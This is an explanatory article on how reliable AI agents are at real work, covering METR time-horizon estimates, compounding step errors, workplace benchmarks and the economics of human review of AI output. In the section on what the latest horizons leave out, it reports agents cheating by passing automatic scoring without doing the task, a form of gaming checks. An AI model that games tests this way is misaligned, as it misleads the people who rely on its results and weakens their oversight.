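Assuming b = 1 makes recent models look slightly more reliable than they are. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's readings for six models released between November 2025 and April 2026. Their 80% horizons are between four and ten times shorter than their 50% horizons, which implies slopes between about 0.6 and 0.95. The strongest of the six, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, had a 50% horizon of about 17 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours.

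The 99% row is an extrapolation, and METR doesn't publish a 99% figure. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The curve assumes that success becomes almost certain as tasks get shorter, but LLMs occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. If a model fails one easy task in fifty for reasons unrelated to length, it can't reach 99% success at any task length.

These stray failures also distort the other estimates. METR recalculated the results for Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve dropped more steeply.

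METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates and expects stricter horizons to follow a similar trend. If the 80% horizon stays six times shorter than the 50% horizon and both double every four months, later models would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about ten months after a model first reached 50%. This is compatible with the finding that reliability has barely improved, because failures can become rarer without becoming easier to predict. A horizon rises when a model fails less often, while the consistency score measures whether the remaining failures fall on the same tasks each time.

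Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For the same reason, an employer can't assume an agent is safer with a 3-minute task than with a 20-minute one.

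### What the latest horizons leave out

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week here means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the earlier ratios between the 50% and 80% horizons still hold, the 80% horizon would be between four and ten hours.

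These readings are very uncertain. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. In the previous set, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, so METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 5 to 61 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that to measure a model, METR needs some tasks it can solve and some it can't, and that Opus 4.6 had begun to solve some of the hardest.

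Some agents also cheat by passing the automatic scoring without doing the task as intended. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success, but considered neither figure sound. Agents could similarly fool employers who rely on automatic checks.

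Even an accurate horizon would not show which jobs AI can do, for three reasons that METR gives. First, its human testers come to each task with little background, like a new hire. An employee who already knows the project would work faster, so an eight-hour horizon corresponds to less than eight hours of that employee's work. Second, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to vary greatly between fields. Third, most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

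### How errors compound over many steps

Suppose an agent must get ten steps right to process a refund, and its chance of success at each step doesn't depend on the others. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of refunds. At 99% per step it completes about 90%, and it would need 99.9% per step to complete 99%. Longer tasks fail more often. At 95% per step, the agent would complete about 36% of twenty-step tasks.

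An agent that can find and fix its own mistakes can complete more multi-step tasks, even if its first attempts are no better. Suppose it still gets each step right 95% of the time on the first attempt, but detects four out of five of its errors and corrects 95% of those on a second attempt. Its success rate per step rises to 98.8%, and it completes about 89% of ten-step refunds instead of 60%.

How much recovery helps depends on the kind of error. When a tool times out, it returns an error message, so the agent can try again. But a refund on the wrong order may look exactly like a correct one, and trying again won't bring the money back. Retrying also does little if the agent makes the same mistake every time. It helps most when the agent fails only some of the time and its correct answers can be identified, as they sometimes can in software by running a test suite. Agents can therefore be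 more dependable in programming than their first attempts suggest, but inconsistency remains a serious problem in work without such tests.

The steps may not be independent either. If the same unusual 5% of refunds cause the errors at every step, the agent completes 95% of refunds, not 60%. METR's data don't fit simple compounding well. If agents failed at a steady rate for every minute of human work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but the measured one is between a tenth and a quarter. Agents fail short tasks more often than the steady rate predicts, probably because tasks of equal length differ a lot in difficulty. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans also push the 80% figure down.

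### Results on realistic work

Some newer tests more closely resemble the work an employer would ask for. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model can operate a computer, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers a much wider range of office work. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* explains that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks, which come from 44 occupations and include making spreadsheets and slide decks from reference files. A high score is evidence that a model can produce a good document when someone has already gathered the material and defined the job, but weaker evidence that it could find out what a client wanted or produce a good document every time.

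OpenAI has also published results on tasks its own employees assign to its models. Faisal reports that in November 2026 the company found the models do worse on these than on the easier tasks in METR's original set, where a program can check the answer.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used these data and similar figures from Google to estimate the length of task that agents can complete with 80% success inside each company. According to Faisal's summary, the estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam calculates that extrapolations from METR's tests give task lengths 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. This is strong evidence that success on tidy tasks overstates what agents can do unaided in a workplace, even one full of people who know how to use them.

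The size of the gap is less certain. Staff choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may choose harder ones as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible as requested, and a person would fail those too.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole projects that clients had paid for. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it includes 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human graders compare the agent's work with a professional's and count a project as automated only if the agent's work is at least as good. When the index was launched, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached roughly 16% about eight months later, about double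 the score of Claude Opus 4.8.

That figure is low partly because the index includes many projects in architecture, animation and other visual work, where AI models trained mainly on text are at a disadvantage. A project that is nearly right also scores zero, even if the agent has saved labour by producing a draft that a designer could fix in an hour. The index measures how often a client could do without the freelancer, so it is a poor guide to how much faster a freelancer could work with AI.

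*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

METR's newest tasks also show a weakness in judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design tests of AI that METR's researchers could use, and that the staff judged none of the designs useful. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

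The percentages from these tests can't be compared directly, because the tests differ in difficulty and realism. Together they suggest that late-2026 agents can finish a large share of well-defined computer tasks alone, but a much smaller share of whole projects. Developers can more easily train a model on millions of attempts when a program can mark the answers, as in mathematics and coding, than when success is slow to appear or a matter of opinion.

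### People make mistakes too

These scores would be easier to interpret alongside the scores of ordinary workers. The Remote Labor Index compares an agent's work with a professional's finished work, so that professional effectively scores 100%. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes do worse than the first, and so would also fail the test.

METR's horizons have a similar bias. A review on the blog emptysqua.re notes that the human testers in METR's original paper also failed some tasks. Some testers quit, some handed in an incorrect solution, and others hit the eight-hour limit. To set the length of each task, METR used only the attempts that succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the failed attempts taken into account, and the models' horizons rose by between 28% and 47%. How fast the horizons doubled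 hardly changed, so human failure affects estimates of how good AI is now more than estimates of how fast it is improving.

Some of the models' apparent unreliability on the airline test came from mistakes in its answer key. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty tasks, the models' accuracy rose significantly and their confidence became a better guide to their success.

People fail at even trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts, according to research cited by METR. Someone who made mistakes at that rate in every step, and never corrected one, would get between 5% and 10% of ten-step jobs wrong. Offices do better than that when people notice their own mistakes or a colleague catches them. A fair comparison is therefore between an AI agent and a person whose mistakes can be caught in these ways, with the agent also getting the benefit of whatever checks already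 exist.

How much an agent's error rate matters depends on the error rate of the staff it would replace. Suppose a company's staff get 30 of every 1,000 refunds wrong and an agent would get 50 wrong. Switching to the agent adds 20 errors per 1,000 refunds, and whether that saves money depends on the wages saved, the cost of those extra errors and the cost of catching them. If the staff got 60 wrong, the agent would reduce errors even if nobody checked its work.

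Even with the same error rate, an AI model and an employee can pose different risks. An employee who misunderstands the refund policy affects only the customers they serve, but the same mistake by a model that handles every enquiry could give thousands of customers the wrong answer before anyone notices. An employee who is unsure can also ask a supervisor, while an agent with poor discrimination may not flag the cases it is likely to get wrong. On the other hand, a company can correct a model's instructions once for all future enquiries, whereas it would have to retrain each employee separately.

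## When is AI that has to be checked cheaper than a person?

An AI agent usually costs much less to run than a person costs to employ. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared the two on the same tasks. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents running on two now-outdated models cost $0.94 and $2.39. On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88% less time. But an employer also pays a checking cost, which is the human time and money spent instructing the AI and reviewing and repairing its output.

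Checking can use up most of the saving. OpenAI announced its GDPval test of office work by saying that the best models could do the tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that, according to GDPval's own paper, GPT-5 makes the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster once an expert reviews every output and redoes the failures. Even if the model never failed, review time would limit the speedup to 3.6 times.

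### The break-even success rate

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a series of steps that either a person or an AI can do. For a single step, AI is cheaper when:

checking time ÷ q < manual time

Here q is the AI's success rate, manual time is how long a person takes without AI, and checking time is how long a person spends instructing the AI and reviewing one attempt. Dividing by q accounts for failed attempts. An AI that succeeds half the time needs two attempts per success on average, and someone has to check each one.

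Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and instructing the AI and checking its answer takes 15. The AI breaks even at a success rate of 15/60, or 25%, so even a model that usually fails can save time. If instructing and checking take 45 minutes instead, the break-even rate rises to 75%. A model that succeeds 60% of the time would therefore save time in the first case but not in the second.

The formula assumes that the AI keeps trying until it succeeds, which won't work if it fails on the same cases every time. A worker could instead give it one attempt and do the task by hand if it fails. The break-even success rate is the same, but the saving above it is smaller. With 15 minutes of checking and a 50% success rate, repeated attempts reduce the average time to 30 minutes, while a single attempt reduces it to 45.

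The break-even rate also depends on the checker's wage. If only a senior colleague who earns twice as much can check the answer, 15 minutes of checking costs as much as 30 minutes of the original worker's time, and the break-even rate doubles to 50%. But many offices already review what their staff produce. If a manager on the same pay as the worker spends 10 minutes reviewing each task done by hand, doing the task by hand takes 70 minutes of staff time, and the break-even rate is about 21%.

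### Checking once for several steps

The savings can be much larger if nobody checks the steps in between. A data scientist might ask an AI to fetch some data, analyse it and write a report, then read only the report. This is an AI chain, a run of consecutive steps done by AI in which a person checks only the last result. Its expected cost in human time is:

checking time for the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

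Each q is the success rate of one step. A longer chain fails more often, but it still needs only one check per attempt.

Suppose a job has three equal steps, each of which takes a person 20 minutes to do by hand or 15 minutes to check if AI does it. Giving AI just one step is worthwhile only if its success rate is above 75%, but giving it several steps in a row is worthwhile at a much lower success rate.

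| Success rate of each step | All three by hand | AI does two in a chain | AI does all three in a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 minutes | 62 | 69 |
| 62% | 60 | 59 | 63 |
| 65% | 60 | 56 | 55 |
| 80% | 60 | 43 | 29 |
| 95% | 60 | 37 | 17 |

If AI's success rate is below about 61%, the company doesn't use it. Between about 61% and 64%, AI does two of the three steps and a person does the third. Above that, AI does all three and a person checks once. An improvement of about three percentage points can therefore take the company from using no AI to using it for every step.

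The human time needed doesn't fall as suddenly. At 65%, the job still takes almost 55 minutes, but the worker now spends them instructing AI and checking its attempts. Each percentage point above that initially saves about two and a half minutes, whereas improvements below 61% saved nothing. A company could gain nothing from several generations of AI models and then a lot from the next, even if the technology had improved at a steady rate.

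A chain can also include a step that AI does badly. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, AI gets the first step right 95% of the time, the second 30% and the third 90%. The second step takes a person only 6 minutes, so a person should do it if it is considered alone. But the first step takes 25 minutes by hand, and checking the final result takes 4. Having AI do all three steps takes 15.6 minutes on average, compared with 35.4 if each step goes to whichever of the two is faster at that step alone. The chain succeeds about one time in four, so it needs about four checks on average, which together still take less time than doing the first step by hand.

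This result holds only if a four-minute check of the last step reveals any mistake in the first two. That may be realistic if a wrong figure would stop the final accounts from balancing. It is less realistic for a report, where a reader may not notice that the AI left out a month of sales. If properly checking the three-step job took 15 minutes per step, chaining would save nothing over checking each step as it was finished. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains might take longer to check, but argue that adding a step still helps as long as the extra checking costs less than handling that step separately.

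The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, no chain is worthwhile and a person does everything in 28 minutes. If the two good steps are consecutive, AI does both and the total falls to about 24 minutes. Both versions of the job would get the same exposure score, because the score counts steps regardless of their order.

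Some evidence suggests that people already use AI in this way. Demirer and colleagues combined lists of each occupation's tasks with data on which tasks people do with Claude, and had an LLM put the tasks in their likely order. Tasks done with AI came in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, longer than in random orderings. Among similar tasks in different occupations, AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one just before or after. AI tasks also clustered in a catalogue of business processes where practitioners had recorded the real order of the steps. In that catalogue, workflows with scattered exposed steps used less AI than others with the same exposure, but the researchers couldn't detect this effect across occupations.

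These are associations, and neighbouring tasks may resemble each other in ways the comparison doesn't capture. The usage data also don't show whether anyone checked the work between steps. The average run was 1.45 tasks, so long chains were still rare in the data, which came from a 2025 study of people's conversations with a chatbot. Agents that carry out many steps on their own have improved a lot since then.

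### Errors that get past the check

So far we have assumed that the reviewer spots every failure. Real reviewers miss some, and those that cause harm later are called escaped errors. Demirer and colleagues' model leaves out escaped errors, but including them can reverse its answer.

Return to the 60-minute task with 15 minutes of instructing and checking. Suppose AI succeeds 90% of the time, the reviewer catches 80% of its errors, and each error that escapes costs 40 hours to put right. Out of 100 attempts, 90 are correct and 10 are wrong. The reviewer rejects eight of the wrong ones and accepts the other 92 outputs, including two errors, so about 2.2% of accepted outputs are wrong. The expected cost of each accepted output is:

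(checking time + m × loss) ÷ (q + m)

Here m is the share of attempts that are wrong but pass review, which is 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. If each missed error causes a loss of 2,400 minutes, the total is 63 ÷ 0.92, or about 68 minutes. That is more than the 60 minutes a person would take, even though using the AI takes only 16 minutes of human time.

But this comparison assumes that the person never makes a mistake. If people get the task wrong 1% of the time, and their errors are as costly as the AI's, doing it by hand comes to an average of 84 minutes (60 for the task and 24 for errors), and AI is cheaper again.

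| Who does the work | Human time | Errors in accepted work | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who makes no errors | 60 minutes | 0% | 0 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Person who errs 1% of the time | 60 | 1% | 24 | 84 |
| AI, reviewer catches 80% of errors | 16 | 2.2% | 52 | 68 |
| AI, reviewer catches 90% of errors | 16 | 1.1% | 26 | 43 |
| AI, nobody checks | 5 | 10% | 240 | 245 |

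The last row assumes that 5 of the 15 minutes are spent instructing the AI and 10 reviewing its work. If someone also reviewed the person's work, with the same 80% chance of catching an error, the second row would fall from 84 minutes to about 75, still more than the AI's 68. In this example, AI with a reviewer who catches 80% of errors is cheaper than an unchecked person who makes more than about one mistake in 280 tasks, and few employers know their staff's error rate that precisely.

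An employer may not know what a mistake costs either. Lijo suggests calculating the break-even cost per error by dividing the time AI saves on each task by the number of extra errors it lets through. Here, AI saves about 44 minutes and adds about 0.022 errors per task compared with an error-free person, so it is worth using if an escaped error costs less than about 33 hours of labor. A wrong figure in an internal memo would probably cost less than that, but one in a regulatory filing might cost far more.

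Employers save the most human time when they can stop checking altogether. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) treats a review as worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate by more than the cost of the review divided by the loss from an error. If a review takes ten minutes and an error wastes 40 hours, the review has to remove at least 0.42 errors per hundred tasks. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors is then no longer worth using once the AI is right about 99.5% of the time. If an error wastes only an hour, even a reviewer who catches every error isn't worth using once the AI is right more than about 83% of the time.

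The time spent checking can also fall well before checking stops. Lijo models a reviewer who takes five minutes, on average, to find an error if there is one. An error takes ten minutes to fix if the reviewer finds it and ten hours if they miss it. A careful reviewer would spend about 12 minutes checking the work of an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, but less than one minute if it is wrong 1% of the time. Below an error rate of 0.85%, they wouldn't check at all. Until the AI reaches that point, improving it makes the work faster but no more accurate, because the reviewer responds by checking less.

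All this requires knowing how often the AI is wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, the company would have to check 352 outputs of the same kind and find no errors. If a reviewer instead guesses that an AI with a 10% error rate is wrong only 1% of the time, they appear to save about 12 minutes per task, but the extra errors they miss leave the company 33.5 minutes worse off. Lijo found a similar pattern in a small experiment in which one AI reviewed another's work. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, up from none.

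### Is doing the work getting cheaper faster than checking it?

If checking is the main cost of using AI, the future of many jobs depends on how quickly that cost falls. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that it will fall much more slowly than the cost of doing the work. More computing power and accumulated knowledge make AI cheaper to use, but checking depends on human time and experience. In their model:

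cost of verifying = reviewer's wage × feedback delay ÷ reviewer's experience

Feedback delay is how long a mistake takes to become apparent. It ranges from milliseconds for code that won't run to years for a bad investment, and the reviewer remains responsible for the result throughout. An experienced reviewer can often tell sooner whether something is wrong, but also earns more. If experts' higher pay outweighs the time they save, using one makes verification more expensive. Catalini and colleagues conclude that agents will be able to do more and more work that nobody can afford to check. This is a prediction from theory, since they don't estimate either cost from data.

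The argument that checking slows job loss is least convincing where software can do the checking. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested models on short tasks with a single exact answer, such as adding numbers and solving Sudoku puzzles, and used a program to mark the answers. The best models got 82.5% right at roughly a cent per attempt, while a person might typically earn 25 cents for each correct answer. A test suite can similarly check new code in seconds, and a proof checker can confirm each line of a formal proof without a mathematician reading it. These checks get cheaper as computing does, but they can miss problems, such as code that passes every test and still does something the customer didn't want.

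Catalini and colleagues accept that some checks are easy, but they count checks that software can perform, such as unit tests, as part of doing the work. "Verification" then mostly means checking that no one has automated yet, so the claim that it stays expensive is partly true by definition. A forecast of job losses depends more on how much work moves from human checking to software checking each year, which their model doesn't measure.

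AI can also reduce the time people spend checking. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software engineering, recommends that agents turn raw machine logs into evidence people can read quickly. Useful warnings of likely errors help even more. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested AI on six kinds of paperwork from financial firms. When the AI didn't indicate its confidence, a reviewer had to check everything. When it had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share that needed checking fell to 49%, and errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 setups. In the 60-minute example, halving the ten minutes of reviewing would cut total checking time from 15 minutes to about 10.

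Asking the AI to check its own work helped much less. A second pass reduced the share that needed human review only from 49% to 44%, took almost twice as long to run, and kept errors within the limit in 16 of the 20 setups. Catalini and colleagues predict that using AI to verify AI will create false confidence, because two systems with the same blind spots will miss the same mistakes. Checking with a different kind of software, such as a program that recalculates the totals, would avoid much of this problem.

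Even when AI finds errors, people may have to fix them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated using AI to find payment errors in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When staff reviewed only the cases AI flagged, raising the share of detectable errors it found from 60% to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions that met an error target from 17 to 21. Raising the share of flagged errors that staff corrected from 60% to 100% had the same effect.

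Catalini and colleagues' claim is strongest for work that takes as much expertise to check as to do. Someone checking an AI's summary of a patient's visit, for example, has to know which details matter. *One note in three* (2026) examined medical notes written by three AI products and found that the share with a reported fault ranged from 28% to 97% depending only on the standard of review. Employers can't calculate a break-even rate unless they can say what counts as an error. Ahuja found that the AI's stated confidence was almost useless for summaries of long documents. Ahuja also concludes that a tool pays for itself even with full review if checking is much cheaper than producing the work, as when copying details out of a contract. It doesn't pay for itself if checking takes nearly as long as making the decision.

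Their equation also leaves out the AI's success rate. A company can cut the cost of checking by safely doing fewer checks, even if each check gets no cheaper. In Lijo's model, the time spent checking falls by more than 90% as the error rate drops from 10% to 1%. Human checking is therefore likely to protect jobs longest where errors are expensive, slow to appear and hard to count, because the company can't then show that checking is no longer needed. Catalini and colleagues add that automating junior work removes the experience people need to become expert reviewers, which would make checking more expensive later.

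### When someone else pays for the mistakes

A company compares its own costs, which may not include all the harm its errors cause. Suppose it bears a tenth of the 40-hour loss in the earlier example, and its customers bear the rest. AI with a reviewer then costs the company about 22 minutes per task, compared with 60 for a person who makes no errors. The company will switch to AI, even though the total cost to everyone rises from 60 minutes to 68. If it bears less than about 6% of the loss, its cheapest option is AI without checking, which raises the total cost to 245 minutes.

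Catalini and colleagues expect companies to pay for expert checking where the law makes them responsible for failures, as in healthcare and finance, and to skip it where the harm is spread thinly or takes years to appear. Competition may also lead companies to skip checking. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray describes companies whose AI produces more code than their staff can review line by line, and says they often release it anyway.

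An employee may also have less to lose from an error than the employer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking. The worker saves effort by skipping the check, while the employer bears most of the loss from a failure. Workers who differ only slightly in their ability to spot errors can then make completely different choices. A better AI can lower the quality of some workers' output, because it gives them more reason to rely on it without checking.

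The need for checking protects jobs only if the employer has to pay for mistakes. If courts held a company liable for everything its agents told customers, it would have more reason to keep people in the process. A weak liability rule could bring job losses forward even if AI didn't improve. Some of those jobs might return if customers left or regulators later imposed fines.

### Why hard cases keep so much of the work

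Suppose a company has 100 customer service representatives, and AI can resolve 80% of its enquiries, passing the rest to a person. The company may still need more than 20 representatives, because the cases that AI can't handle are often the ones that take longest. If each takes twice as long as the average enquiry, that 20% of cases accounts for 40% of the original work, and the company needs 40 people.

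It may need more, because these cases can also take longer than before. The representative has to find out what the AI has already told the customer, who may be annoyed at having to explain the problem again. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* warns that automation leaves people responsible for rare and difficult cases while depriving them of the routine practice that would help them respond well. Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, calculates that if the time spent on each of these exceptions rises by half, they take up 60% of the original hours. If reviewing the routine cases also takes a tenth of the time that people used to spend on them, the company needs 66 representatives to handle the same number of enquiries, so AI that resolves 80% of the cases removes only 34% of the work.

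The result depends heavily on these assumptions. Canale uses invented figures to work through four scenarios for a group of 140 staff who review proposed company projects. In all four, exceptions make up 23% of cases and 47% of the original work. If AI also halves the time that people spend on exceptions, and routine cases need only a light review, 44 staff are enough. If exceptions take 50% longer, routine cases need more review, and correcting and maintaining the system takes up staff time, the same workload needs 169 people. The scenarios don't show which outcome is more likely, but the share of cases AI handles clearly isn't enough to predict whether staffing will fall at all.

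*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) modelled a set of public-sector teams that each lost one post and gave some of the remaining work to AI. In the model, 92% of the time this freed went to work that only people could do, mostly checking AI output, handling its exceptions and taking responsibility for the results. Real managers might cut more posts instead of finding new work for the staff.

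Someone also has to maintain the system and update its rules, however few cases it handles. In another of Canale's invented examples, a type of review that comes up five times a month takes 120 hours of staff time without AI and 174 hours with it, mainly because upkeep takes 66 hours. At 95 reviews a month, using the same system takes 7% less staff time than doing the work by hand. Replacing staff can therefore be worthwhile for large employers and outsourcing firms that handle thousands of similar cases, but not for small offices doing the same work.

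## How do workplaces check AI output, and what does it cost them?

Anthropic asked more than 80,000 people around the world about AI, and unreliability was the concern they raised most often, Rabanser and colleagues report. That category includes invented facts, other inaccuracies and the burden of checking for them. The survey does not show how many hours people spend checking. The best measurements of checking time come from software development, because programmers' ordinary tools record who wrote each line of code and whether anyone kept it.

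### Trials with experienced programmers

In the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers work through 246 real tasks, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

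Screen recordings show that the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and another 4% waiting for it. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing and cleaning up would take about 11 minutes. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

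Low reliability was only one of five likely causes of the slowdown. Another was that the programmers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time. The study also used early-2025 models, which were far weaker than late-2026 agents. The programmers' mistaken belief that AI had saved them time is a more lasting warning, because many employers rely on their staff's estimates of how much time AI saves.

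METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones, but the results for both groups are compatible with a slowdown of up to 9%. The bigger problem for the trial was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Others ran several agents at once and had trouble saying how long each task took.

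The missing tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is larger than its estimates. AI probably slowed down experts working on familiar code in early 2025 and sped them up a year later, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

### More code, but few more releases

When programmers write code faster, their output of finished software doesn't rise at the same rate. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similar developer who was active in the same week a year earlier, and measured the difference 21 to 30 weeks later. In the results below, a commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request asks colleagues to review changes before they join the main project, and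 a release is a version published for users.

| Tool | Lines changed | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Agents working alongside the developer | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Agents working unattended | +658% | +34% | +72% | not measured |
| All three combined | about 17 times as many | +180% | +150% | +30% |

Agents working alongside the developer multiplied the amount of code by more than eight but raised releases by only a fifth. This pattern fits a process in which people have to do something with the code before anyone can use it. In the researchers' model, each stage combines incoming work with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that no amount of code could make up for missing human effort. If code and effort have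 equal weight, which is a simplification, the output of one stage is:

(½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, doubling the code without adding effort raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. To release much more software, people would have to work more on the later stages, or AI would have to take over those stages too.

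Checking is only part of that human effort. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, argue that the remaining bottlenecks are deciding what to build, verifying the result and being accountable for it. They support this with an eightfold rise in code and a 30% rise in releases, but those two figures are for different sets of tools. The GitHub data also don't show whether a release was held up by review or because nobody had decided which features customers wanted.

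The estimates have other weaknesses. AI tends to write longer code, so counting lines exaggerates its contribution. Developers may also take up a new tool just as they become busier. Those who adopted Docker, a popular tool that doesn't use AI, made 23% more commits in the long run, though that is well below the 109% increase for agents. The extra software also may not be useful. The number of new apps has grown in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of them.

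Data from individual companies show similar gaps. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that each researcher's output has therefore at least doubled, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before, though some colleagues disagree. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an engineer at the software company JetBrains doubled their use of AI from one week to another, their commits rose by only about 10%. Some of the extra use may be wasted, but engineers also used agents for analysis, research and planning, which commits don't record.

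### How much of the agents' code people keep

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. About 59% of the code the agents wrote ended up in the developers' commits. Developers chose not to keep most of the rest. In 92 of 100 deletions that the researchers examined by hand, the deleted code had not reappeared in any form.

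Commentators often quote 44%, which comes from the first release of the data in April 2026. By September the collection had grown from 205 projects to 707 and included a wider mix of agents. The higher September figure may mean that agents have improved, but it may also reflect the different projects and people.

If an agent can rewrite faulty code in a few minutes, the main loss is the time people spend working out what is wrong with it. In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts. The agent stopped to ask them a question only about 3% of the time, so people had to notice most of the problems themselves.

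The median session took 10.7 minutes per 100 committed lines when the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which programmers call vibe coding, and 5.5 minutes when the developer wrote some of the code too. These times leave out work done outside the session, and developers may use vibe coding for different kinds of project. The developers had also all chosen to publish their sessions, and the data leave out sessions whose output they abandoned altogether, so the share of code that survives is probably lower than 59%.

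### Poor work passed to colleagues

Most offices don't record which sentences an AI wrote, so researchers have to ask people. In September 2025, BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 US desk workers about "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports that 40% had received workslop in the past month and that each case took about two hours to deal with. It estimates the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 53% of employees admit to sending it at least some of the time.

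The two hours greatly overstate the time AI adds, because poor work takes time to fix whoever produced it. A BetterUp scientist told AB magazine that recipients spent only about 20 minutes more than they would have if the sender hadn't used AI. If only those 20 minutes count, the monthly cost falls from $186 to about $32, and the annual cost for the company of 10,000 falls from $9 million to about $1.5 million. Even these figures depend on people's memories and their guesses about which work came from AI.

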